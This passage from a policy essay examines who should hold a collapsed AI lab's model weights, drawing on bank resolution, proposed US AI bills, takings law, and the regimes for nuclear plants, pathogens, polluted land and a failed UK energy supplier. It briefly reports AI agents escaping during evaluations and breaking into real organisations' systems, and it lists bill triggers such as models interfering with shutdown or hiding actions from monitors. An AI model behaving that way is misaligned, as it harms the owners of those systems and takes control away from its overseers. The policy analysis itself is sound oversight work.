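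A containment trigger could also fire much too early. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Neither lab was about to collapse, and moving their models to new holders would have been far too drastic. It would also have discouraged other labs from looking for similar incidents. A breakout should lead to an inspection and perhaps a shutdown of the model. It justifies a change of custody only if the lab can't or won't fix the problem.

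A court can establish that a lab broke the law, but that may take years. Labs also write the safety frameworks they must follow, so a lab can make a breach less likely by promising less. And many breaches, such as filing a report a week late, are weak evidence of whether the lab can guard its weights. A narrower rule in banking law would be more useful, which lets regulators close a bank that wilfully violates a final order to stop an unsafe practice. If a lab ignored an order to repair its security, the supervisor would have a good reason to take the model away.

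These measures are better reasons to prepare for a transfer than to seize a model. Any one of them could let the supervisor send staff into the lab to list the weights and contact possible holders. If the lab recovered, the staff could leave, as the FDIC's do when a troubled bank finds its own buyer. To take custody, the supervisor should have to find that the lab can no longer guard the model, or soon won't be able to. The law could also give the supervisor a deadline, perhaps 14 days after its staff arrive, to make that finding or explain to Congress why it hasn't. Otherwise the supervisor might wait too long, as regulators did in the 1980s.

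### Who would know enough to prepare?

Outsiders have recently started working inside the leading labs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has let in four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

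These evaluators could save a receiver a lot of time because they may know which engineers understand the classifiers and whether the lab's list of its weights is complete. They are less likely to know when the lab will run out of money. Their contracts should also let them warn the public supervisor immediately, without the lab's consent, because a delay that is harmless for an ordinary report could be disastrous when a lab is failing.

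However, an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish is closer to an auditor than to a bank examiner. *Who Can Say No?* identifies three things that make bank supervision work and that Anthropic's plan leaves out. The bank doesn't pay its supervisor, so it can't stop paying after a disagreement. The supervisor can go from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. Ultimately, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product.

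Neither lab's arrangement gives the evaluators a receiver's power to take control of the lab's property, sign a contract with a buyer or order a cloud host to lock an account. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a contract that would let an embedded team stop a few specified actions, such as starting a very large training run. There is a precedent in New York's banks, which supervised one another by agreement before the United States had a central bank. But a contract is a poor basis for handling a collapse, because a bankrupt lab's estate could reject it.

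Congress may give this job to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act, a bill it is considering, would require the largest labs to hire a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. This would improve on a voluntary arrangement. But a lab that is running out of money doesn't necessarily pose an imminent catastrophic risk, so the verifier might not have to report it until after the guards had left.

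A supervisor might not use its strongest powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### What can US officials order now?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers within days of the launch, but Anthropic kept the weights. Existing export controls can also block some buyers, but they can't make a lab hand over its weights or make anyone else accept them. An order like Commerce's depends on the lab's staff to carry it out, and a collapsed lab may have no staff.

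The voluntary framework for testing models before release gives officials less power but more information. If a lab collapsed, officials who had tested its model would already know how dangerous it was. But they might know nothing about a model the lab had kept for internal use, since no release would have prompted a review.

A president may need authority from Congress to seize the weights. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do so without that authority. New Consensus suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law from the same period that lets the president direct scarce resources to national defence, to allocate a failing company's computing power and intellectual property to a public receiver. Allocating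 chips seems close to the law's original purpose, but taking a company's most valuable trade secret would go much further, and a court might well see it as similar to Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

### Would the Kill Switch or FRONTIER bills allow it?

Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on July 23, 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in response to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

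The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to restrict a model or shut it down after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended model conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. An incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. This exception is odd because the bill was prompted by OpenAI's breakout, in which agents escaped during training and evaluations. The government could argue that the testing was no longer structured once the agents had reached another company's systems, but OpenAI could argue that the exception still applied.

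A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system had behaved). This is the only clear duty in either bill to keep the weights after an emergency order. It would stop a panicking lab from deleting the evidence, but it applies only after an order and doesn't specify how securely or for how long the company must keep the weights. If the model turned out to be too dangerous to keep, the duty would make deleting it harder.

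The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, although this might not deter a bankrupt lab, since its creditors would bear most of the fine.

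The Kill Switch bill doesn't expressly let the Secretary move custody. An order must be proportionate and "may include" the listed actions, so a Secretary who read the list as non-exhaustive might claim the power to make a lab move its weights to a safer site. But the order applies only to the company responsible for the model, so the Secretary couldn't appoint a new holder. The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A custodian that only stored the weights would earn nothing from them, so the bill wouldn't cover it.

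The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Unlike the Kill Switch bill, this one would let the government act before anything had gone wrong.

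A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The lab could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. Courts generally couldn't review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

Parts of the FRONTIER Act would help greatly in a transfer. An emergency order would bind the lab's successors, so a shell company that bought the model couldn't escape it. The order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The Secretary could require specified security measures as a condition of using the model. For example, an order might bar everyone it binds from running the model at a site that can't keep out state-backed hackers.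 This would rule out many bad holders, though it wouldn't choose the new one. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, which would probably deter a manager of a bankrupt lab more than a fine would.

However, the bill's emergency powers cover only a model's development, deployment and internal use, even though its definition of catastrophic risk covers storage. If a collapsed lab stopped running its model and left the weights on an unguarded server, the Secretary would apparently have nothing to suspend. The emergency section also doesn't require anyone to preserve the weights.

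The FRONTIER Act might even prevent a transfer. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a lab's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and taking the weights away would limit that use. A future law on failed labs could authorise a transfer on those grounds only if it expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. The Kill Switch bill contains no such reference, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, lawyers could dispute how they fit together.

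| Power | What officials could do | Duty to keep the weights | Could it move custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Block access or transfers that need a licence | No | No, but they could block some buyers |
| Voluntary framework | Examine a model before release, if the lab agrees | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Restrict or stop a model after an incident | Yes, after an order | Not expressly, and not to a new holder |
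| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Suspend or restrict use before an incident | Not in its emergency section | No, but it could set security conditions for use |

### Compensation and the courts

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Weights would probably qualify as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. Monsanto had given the government confidential data to get its pesticides approved. The Court found that the company might have a claim to compensation for data submitted while the law promised secrecy, but had none for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then the company knew how the government might use the data.

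This is a good reason to pass a law before any lab is in trouble. Courts have generally rejected similar claims from the owners of seized banks, partly because a bank accepts close supervision in return for deposit insurance. Labs have made no such agreement, but Congress could offer them one, perhaps by making custody rules a condition of federal contracts or of a limit on their liability. Anyone who then invested in a lab would find it hard to argue that they hadn't expected a seizure.

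If the new holder paid for the model, the money would go to the estate, and the dispute would be over the difference between that price and a higher bid the supervisor had rejected. The dispute would be much larger if a public body took the model for nothing. New Consensus would have the government pay for equipment at its current liquidation value and for intellectual property that had already earned revenue, minus the company's debts. Under this formula, the government might owe nothing for an unreleased model, even if rivals would pay billions for it. Congress can propose a formula, but courts decide what compensation is just, and they usually start from the market price.

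Destroying the weights might cost the government less than taking them. When Japanese troops approached Manila in 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay for the terminals. A court might not extend this wartime ruling to a bankrupt lab, but if it did, it would be unfortunate for officials to delete a useful model just to avoid paying for it.

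Court review also has to be quick enough for an emergency. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when a large financial company objects to being taken over, the Treasury secretly asks a federal court in Washington for permission. If the court doesn't decide within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead. A similar rule would suit a temporary change of custody, because a judge who later disagreed could order the model's return. Deleting the model would need a full hearing first, because a successful appeal couldn't restore the weights.

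### Would a collapse plan help?

Dodd-Frank also requires the largest financial companies to write living wills, which are plans for their own failure under ordinary bankruptcy law. If bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, the government can instead use orderly liquidation authority. This lets the FDIC take over a whole financial company, not only its bank, and borrow temporarily from the Treasury to keep it running. The law covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities, so an AI lab doesn't qualify.

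Zhang is sceptical of these tools, though they look like an obvious model for AI labs. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will with the FDIC in 2022. When it failed in March 2023, regulators used neither that plan nor orderly liquidation authority. They guaranteed its uninsured deposits, and the Federal Reserve set up emergency support for the whole banking system. Switzerland also had a plan for resolving Credit Suisse, but arranged a bailout instead that spring.

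Zhang gives two explanations. Living wills and orderly liquidation deal with one company at a time, so they can't reassure people who are worried about every bank. Officials are also very unlikely to try a tool for the first time during a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work. By contrast, people trust purchase-and-assumption because the FDIC has used it so often. Zhang counts 3,520 bank failures since 1933, of which the FDIC resolved 2,496, or 71%, through some form of the method.

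The argument about fear is persuasive, though Silicon Valley Bank is an imperfect test of orderly liquidation. The FDIC already had the power to take over the bank, and the bank's parent company went through an ordinary bankruptcy without causing another panic, so officials may not have needed the extra authority. But they did have a plan for the bank, and it made little difference.

A lab's plan for its own collapse could fail for the same reasons. It might depend on a security team that had left. Three labs might also each name Microsoft as their preferred buyer, and all three plans would be useless if an AI crash hit the labs and Microsoft together. The supervisor should therefore compare the labs' plans and reject any that relied on the same buyer.

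Zhang's remedy is to apply the rules to somewhat smaller financial companies, so that regulators can practise when less is at stake. Labs and officials could practise on retired models. Once a year, a lab could transfer one to a public custodian while an evaluator timed each step, from finding all the copies to locking out former staff. Officials could also join the bankruptcies of smaller AI companies. Character.AI's models probably weren't very dangerous, so the case would have been a low-risk way to practise.

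### If nobody is fit to buy

If every bidder fails the security tests, the best immediate fallback is a temporary public custodian, similar to the bridge bank that the FDIC runs while it looks for a buyer. A national laboratory could fill this role if it had prepared in advance. It would stop running the dangerous model, pay the security staff and secure the weights where they were already stored.

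Stopping all of a lab's services could also cause harm. New Consensus points out that hospitals, power grids and government agencies may depend on them. But most of these customers don't need the lab's most dangerous model. The Kill Switch bill suggests moving such operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and a custodian could do the same. For example, it could run a hospital's software on last year's model and keep this year's locked. The custodian should have a short term, perhaps six months with one extension, so that emergency control doesn't become permanent.

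New Consensus wants public control to be permanent. It proposes a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or FDIC-Tech, to act as receiver for failed technology companies that are important to the economy. This proposal is closer to a resolution system for AI labs than Schneier and Sanders' nationalisation plan. FDIC-Tech could immediately freeze a failed frontier lab's model weights, block their sale, and override contracts or company policies that required their deletion. It would then turn the lab into a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

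New Consensus rejects sales to competitors, citing First Republic's sale to JPMorgan as a warning, so its plan isn't a purchase-and-assumption. The plan would also bar mass layoffs and pay salaries closer to private-sector levels, which might keep the people who understand the safeguards. The power to freeze the weights would be valuable in any system.

The plan deals much less well with dangerous models. It would select companies mainly by how much the economy depends on them, so a small lab with a very dangerous unreleased model might not qualify. It would also treat the weights as a public good and give academic and nonprofit researchers access under strict safety protocols. That may be reasonable for an ordinary model, but with a model that can break into most computers, every additional user is another way for it to leak. The plan also sets no level of security for the site.

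A public owner might also misuse the model. The FRONTIER Act would offer little protection, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Long-term public ownership makes sense only if the model has a lasting public use, such as finding flaws in critical software, and if Congress has set limits on what agencies may do with it.

Ramzanali, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, opposes bailing out AI companies and would use a crash to build public infrastructure. The national laboratories and other public research centres could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud. The government would also fund research that companies had abandoned. Neither proposal covers who would hold a failed lab's weights, but a public custodian could use the data centres to run any model it kept in service. Ramzanali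 also wants to separate AI development from data centres, as US law once separated commercial from investment banking. A cloud company with no models of its own would be a more neutral host for a failed lab's weights.

For most models that no buyer can safely run, sealed storage is better than long-term public operation, because nobody can misuse the model while the lock holds. Storage also leaves time for a better holder to appear. But officials could unseal the model later, perhaps for a purpose nobody would have approved at the start. Requiring a court order to unseal it would help prevent this.

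Destruction prevents that, but only for the copies somebody finds. It is the right choice when no available site can keep out the people who want the model, or when researchers have finished with it and storing it only adds risk. It would be a mistake if a thief already had a copy, because defenders might need the original to learn what the thief could do and prepare for it.

The law should also set a default for when a custodian's term ends without a decision about the model. Sealed storage would be sensible because it is cheap and officials can reverse it. Officials who wanted to run or delete the model would then have to make their case to a court.

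## Do the rules for other dangerous property fit better?

Banking law has no rule about how safely a buyer must keep a failed bank's loans, because loans can't hurt the buyer's neighbours. Nuclear plants, deadly germs and polluted land are dangerous to people nearby, and governments have had to decide who may take them over when an owner gives up or runs out of money. An energy supplier isn't dangerous in the same way, but its customers can be harmed if it stops supplying them. The rules for a change of holder differ greatly across these four cases.

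| Property | Who approves the new holder? | Who pays? | What if the holder goes bankrupt? | What if nobody wants it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The nuclear regulator | The owner, usually from a fund set aside in advance | The licence and its duties continue | The owner must dismantle the plant |
| Dangerous pathogens in the US | Health or agriculture officials | The holder, with no special fund | It must still secure, transfer or destroy them | The holder destroys them |
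| General Motors' polluted sites | The governments involved and a bankruptcy court | Mostly federal taxpayers | A trust takes over the sites | The trust keeps them |
| Bulb, a UK energy supplier | A minister and a court | Taxpayers at first, then the buyer | An administrator keeps it running | The government keeps funding it |

### Nuclear plants

In the United States, nobody can transfer a reactor licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* applies this rule to voluntary and involuntary transfers, and to indirect ones, such as the sale of the licence holder's parent company. A lender that seized a plant from a bankrupt owner would therefore need consent.

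A similar rule, the NRC's *Inalienability of licenses*, covers the right to possess plutonium and enriched uranium, even if the holder never runs a reactor. This would be a useful example for AI law to follow. A company that only stores a model's weights can escape regulation under California's and New York's laws, but it couldn't if possessing the weights required a licence.

The NRC checks whether a nuclear plant's new owner has the expertise to run it safely and the money to operate and later dismantle it. The depth of the technical review depends on how much the plant's staff and organisation will change. A supervisor of AI labs could similarly approve a transfer faster if the weights and security staff stayed in place.

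Before a nuclear plant starts operating, its owner has to arrange funding to dismantle it. The Code of Federal Regulations describes one method, which is to pay the full amount into an account separate from the owner's assets and outside its control. A parent company's guarantee can also count, but it is weaker because the parent may fail too. The NRC used to set the terms of these trusts case by case, as conditions for approving transfers. The NRC (2002) explains that it moved to general rules to make it more certain that the money would be available. A supervisor of AI labs could also start by setting terms case by case, so it wouldn't have to design the perfect trust before the first sale.

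The sale of Vermont Yankee shows how such a fund can attract a buyer for a plant that earns nothing. Its owner, Entergy, shut the reactor in 2014 and planned to finish dismantling it by 2075. NorthStar, a demolition company, offered to finish most of the work by 2030. In January 2019 it bought the plant for $1,000, taking on both the duty to dismantle it and a fund of roughly $500 million. This looks a lot like a purchase-and-assumption, since NorthStar accepted a large liability in return for the money that came with it.

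NorthStar makes more money if it does the work cheaply, so it had a reason to cut corners. Its parent company promised up to $140 million of extra support in case the fund ran short. According to NRC figures, the fund held about $114 million at the end of 2024, against about $72 million of remaining costs. But the spent fuel is still at the site, because the federal government has never opened a permanent place to put it. The custodian of a dangerous model could also end up keeping it permanently at a site that was meant to be temporary.

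A nuclear reactor can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. FirstEnergy Solutions, which had nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. The plants kept operating under their NRC licences, and the reorganised company took them over with the NRC's consent in 2020. However, the plants were still earning income from electricity. A lab whose only valuable model was too dangerous to run would have no such income, so it would depend much more on the fund.

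These funds have a fairly good record. About a decade ago, Utility Dive quoted a statement that no reactor had failed to meet its dismantling duty for lack of money. Oversight has been weaker. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds* (2021) found that staff didn't consistently analyse owners' funding reports and needed to do more to enforce limits on the funds' investments. A supervisor would have to check a lab's custody fund every year, since nobody else would have much reason to.

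Some closed nuclear plants, including Palisades in Michigan, are coming back into use. The best practices listed by the NRC Office of the Inspector General include a licence condition on how a restarting plant uses its dismantling fund. A sealed model might also return to service, and its custody fund shouldn't pay for the relaunch.

The comparison is weakest on time. NorthStar applied to the NRC in February 2017 and got its approval 20 months later. A collapsed lab can't wait that long. In its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025), Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund reports assets of £20.7 billion for a job that may take a century, whereas a dangerous model might need guarding, and therefore funding, for only a few years. However, engineers can estimate the cost of dismantling a reactor from its design, while a lab may not know how dangerous its next model is until after training.

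### Dangerous pathogens

American labs that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with the government. Under *Transfers*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a lab can send these "select agents" only to another registered holder, and only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service approves the transfer. The recipient's registration must also list the agent being sent, so a lab registered only for anthrax can't accept Ebola.

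This arrangement would solve much of the nuclear regime's problem with time. Officials do the slow work of vetting a site before anyone needs it, then approve each shipment separately. Possible holders of AI models could register the same way, some only for sealed storage and others for running a model. When a lab collapsed, the supervisor would already have a list of fit holders and would only have to choose which one gets the model.

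Someone with government approval to handle the agents must pack each shipment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 2 Guidance Document* tells the sender to enter the tracking number, put a copy of the signed form in the shipment and send another to the agency. The recipient must confirm within two business days that the shipment has arrived, and must report it if it is more than 48 hours late. A supervisor could easily adapt these steps for an encrypted drive. But transfers inside one organisation don't need the same approval if a single registration covers both sites. A similar exemption for model weights would be a serious gap, because a cloud company could copy them to another of its data centres without telling anyone.

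Pathogens are the closest of these comparisons because a holder can multiply them. A thief who takes a drop from a vial can grow more, and the vial will look much the same. Labs therefore have to keep an inventory of everything in long-term storage, recording where it is and who has had access. They must also report a theft or loss immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. California's law, by contrast, counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only after death or injury.

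The rules also require a lab that is giving up an agent altogether to notify the government at least five business days before destroying it, so that officials can watch or intervene. Advance notice would be just as useful before anyone deleted a model. If the government revokes a lab's registration, the lab must stop work, secure the agent and follow instructions for disposing of it.

Even with these rules, labs have lost track of what they hold. In 2014 a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and two of them contained live virus. A year later the US Army discovered that one of its labs had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other labs over more than a decade. Its staff thought they had killed the bacteria with radiation. Inventories and destruction procedures are worth having, but there is little reason to expect them to work better for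 files that fit on a pocket-sized drive.

The regime helps much less when a holder goes bankrupt. It doesn't require a lab to set aside money for guards, and it doesn't provide a buyer. These gaps matter less for germs because labs can destroy them cheaply with heat, and another lab often has the same strain. A frontier model may be unique and worth billions, so creditors would fight an order to destroy it.

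Germs are also harder to copy than weights. Growing a pathogen takes equipment and skill, and it can kill a careless thief, whereas anyone can copy a file in minutes. Model weights are more like a pathogen's genetic sequence than a vial of it, and the registration rules do little about published sequences. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

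### General Motors' polluted land

General Motors (GM) filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and five weeks later a judge approved the sale of most of its assets to a new, government-backed company. The old company kept the factories and land that the new one didn't want. Many of these sites had polluted soil or groundwater, and the estate couldn't just abandon them, partly because of *Midlantic*.

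The federal government, 14 states and the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe negotiated a settlement that put 89 sites into a trust, now called RACER. *Building an Environmental Response Trust* (2024), an account by the Environmental Protection Agency, says that the parties held daily conference calls and that nobody had fully worked out what many sites needed. They reached a deal in October 2010, and the trust took over in March 2011, 22 months after the bankruptcy filing. Unlike polluted land, a model's weights might be moved during a delay that long.

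The trust started with $773 million in cash and other assets. EPA's *Case Summary* breaks this down into about $431 million for expected clean-up and monitoring, $68 million for surprises, and $272 million for running the trust and looking after the properties. More than a third of the money went to things like security, taxes, salaries and demolition. The secure building may likewise be only part of the cost of keeping a model.

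The $68 million for surprises, which the parties called a cushion, was the best part of the design. It added about 16% to the expected clean-up budget, and the trust could spend it on any of the 89 sites once that site's own money had run out. Twenty-nine sites started with no clean-up budget because nobody planned any work there, but the cushion was available to them if that changed. According to the EPA, one surprise came in 2017, when the trust found PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in groundwater at a former Delco plant. A custodian with several old models could likewise keep one cushion for all of them, in case a model that had seemed harmless turned out to be dangerous.

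Other failed companies may not be able to afford such a trust. Bunkley (2010) reported in *G.M. Estate to Provide Millions for Cleanup of Old Sites* that most of the money the estate paid came from about $1 billion in taxpayer funds that the Obama administration had given the old company. A lab that failed without a government rescue might leave nothing to put in a trust.

RACER has done well with what it received. By April 2025 it had completed 98 property deals covering more than 5,000 of its roughly 7,000 acres, and regulators had signed off on 58 formerly contaminated parcels, according to TNCP News' *RACER Trust a Catalyst for More Than 72,000 Jobs*. The 72,000 jobs figure comes from a study that the trust itself publicised, and some of those jobs might have existed elsewhere. Clean-up is taking a long time, and the RACER Trust's *2025 Fourth Quarter Progress Report* (2026) describes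 continuing work on a chemical in the bedrock under its former plants in Lansing, Michigan.

Buyers were more willing to take polluted land because the settlement let the government promise not to sue them over contamination that was already there. A model's buyer could get similar protection against claims over leaks from before the sale, but not against claims over anything the buyer did later.

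The GM deal worked because the parties could separate the valuable factories from the polluted land. A dangerous model's file is often both the lab's most valuable asset and the source of the danger. Separation makes sense only when the supervisor has decided nobody should run the model. A buyer could then take the lab's chips, customers and harmless models, while a trust took the dangerous one and enough money to guard it.

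An invented example suggests that creditors could accept this. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion, and everything except the dangerous model sells for $1.5 billion. Guarding the model for three years would cost $60 million, and a 16% cushion would raise that to about $70 million. If the trust were paid first, creditors would recover 14.3 cents on the dollar instead of 15. If the dangerous model could have sold for $2 billion, they would lose far more from not selling it, and they would fight over that loss.

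### Bulb

Britain normally deals with a failed energy supplier by moving its customers to another company, much as the FDIC moves deposits. Twenty-nine suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022, when wholesale prices were rising, and most were handled this way. Bulb, with 1.5 million customers, was too big for that, so the regulator, Ofgem, asked the High Court in November 2021 to put it into special administration. It was the first energy supplier to enter the regime.

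An ordinary administrator works mainly for a company's creditors. Bulb's administrators instead had a legal duty to keep energy flowing to customers at the lowest practicable cost until they could rescue or transfer the business, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). This duty is the most useful idea in the British regime. A law for AI labs could require a failed lab's administrator to put keeping its models secure ahead of getting a good price for them. The administrator could then pay the guards without first persuading creditors that doing so would raise the price.

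Bulb was still difficult to sell. The administrators' advisers contacted 77 possible buyers and investors, but only Octopus Energy, a rival supplier, made a final bid. Volatile prices and uncertain regulation put others off. In December 2022, after 13 months, a court-approved scheme moved Bulb's licence, customers and some of its assets and debts into a new company, which Octopus immediately bought.

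Octopus paid £113 million for the customers. The government put £160 million into the new company to cover the liabilities it took over, and lent its new parent £1.06 billion to provide security for energy purchases. Octopus had to keep the business separate from the rest of its group, and couldn't take dividends or loans out of it until the public had its money back. The ONS, the UK's statistics agency, says the new company also couldn't sell its shares, dissolve itself or change its line of business until the High Court confirmed that the process was complete. Similar restrictions would suit the first months after a model changes hands, when a new holder might otherwise resell it or move it to a shell company.

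The rescue was expected to require £3.02 billion of public money before repayments, according to National Audit Office figures from January 2023. Much of that depended on the price of energy. Ofgem advised fixing at least some prices in advance, but the government told the administrators to buy mostly from day to day. The administrators estimated that this saved £241 million, though it could easily have increased the cost instead.

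Prices then fell, and Octopus repaid about £3 billion in 2024, more than the government had spent supporting the business after the sale. Stone's *Octopus wraps up Bulb acquisition with £3bn payment to government* reports a £1.5 billion profit, but that excludes the cost of running Bulb before the sale. With that cost included, taxpayers were about £6.1 million short in mid-2024, before the final accounts, according to Not Ltd's *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue*. The government planned to recover any shortfall through energy bills. The outcome was very good, but nobody should count on a similar fall in prices to pay for guarding a model.

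Some of Octopus's rivals went to court over what they called an unfair subsidy to the company (Sky News, *Octopus Energy sparks £1.5bn profit for UK from Bulb rescue*, 2024). A supervisor who gave one AI lab a rival's model and public money to look after it could expect similar lawsuits. Without something like the FDIC's protection from injunctions, a lawsuit could leave the weights in a failing lab until the court ruled.

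Bulb is a poor guide to what an administrator should do with the model itself. Its customers were in danger if the service stopped, so the administrators had the simple aim of keeping it running. A lab's customers may also need its service, but the public may be safer with the model switched off. A law that copied the British duty to maintain supply could force an administrator to keep running a model that is too dangerous for anyone to run. The law would instead have to require the administrator to maintain the safeguards and continue the service only where that was safe.

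### What could be added to a bank-style sale?

The pathogen regime's advance registration would fit most easily into a purchase-and-assumption. The FDIC already approves bidders before an auction, and registration would similarly approve sites and security staff before a lab was in trouble. It would help only if several organisations were willing to register. With only one registered holder, the supervisor could still act quickly, but the holder would have no competitors and could set its own price.

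A prepaid fund like the nuclear industry's would then do part of the job of the FDIC's insurance fund. It could pay a buyer to take a model that earns nothing, as Vermont Yankee's fund did for NorthStar. If no buyer was fit to take the model, the money could go with it into a trust like RACER. If the trust's terms already existed, the supervisor wouldn't have to negotiate them for 22 months.

Bulb's regime would change the receiver's first duty. The FDIC has to protect its insurance fund, and a bankruptcy estate is run for creditors. A lab's receiver would have to put the safeguards first, then look for the cheapest way to maintain them. These aims can conflict, since the cheapest registered holder may be barely adequate. The law would need to set a minimum level of security that the receiver could not lower to save money.

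None of these additions would deal with a copy left behind. Entergy no longer had the reactor after NorthStar took over Vermont Yankee, and Bulb could no longer bill its customers after Octopus took them over. RACER's buyers get the only deed to the land. In each case, whoever controls the transfer controls the property, but a lab's former engineer could keep a working copy of the weights even after a lawful sale.

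Pathogen law offers a partial answer, because possessing a select agent without registration can be a crime even for someone who was never part of a transfer. A similar offence for listed model weights would cover the former engineer, the cloud host that forgot about its copy, and anyone who bought a copy from them. It would give people a reason to hand over old drives, especially if the law allowed them a few weeks to do so without penalty. The offence would do little against a foreign intelligence service, and it would have to end for any model whose weights became freely downloadable.
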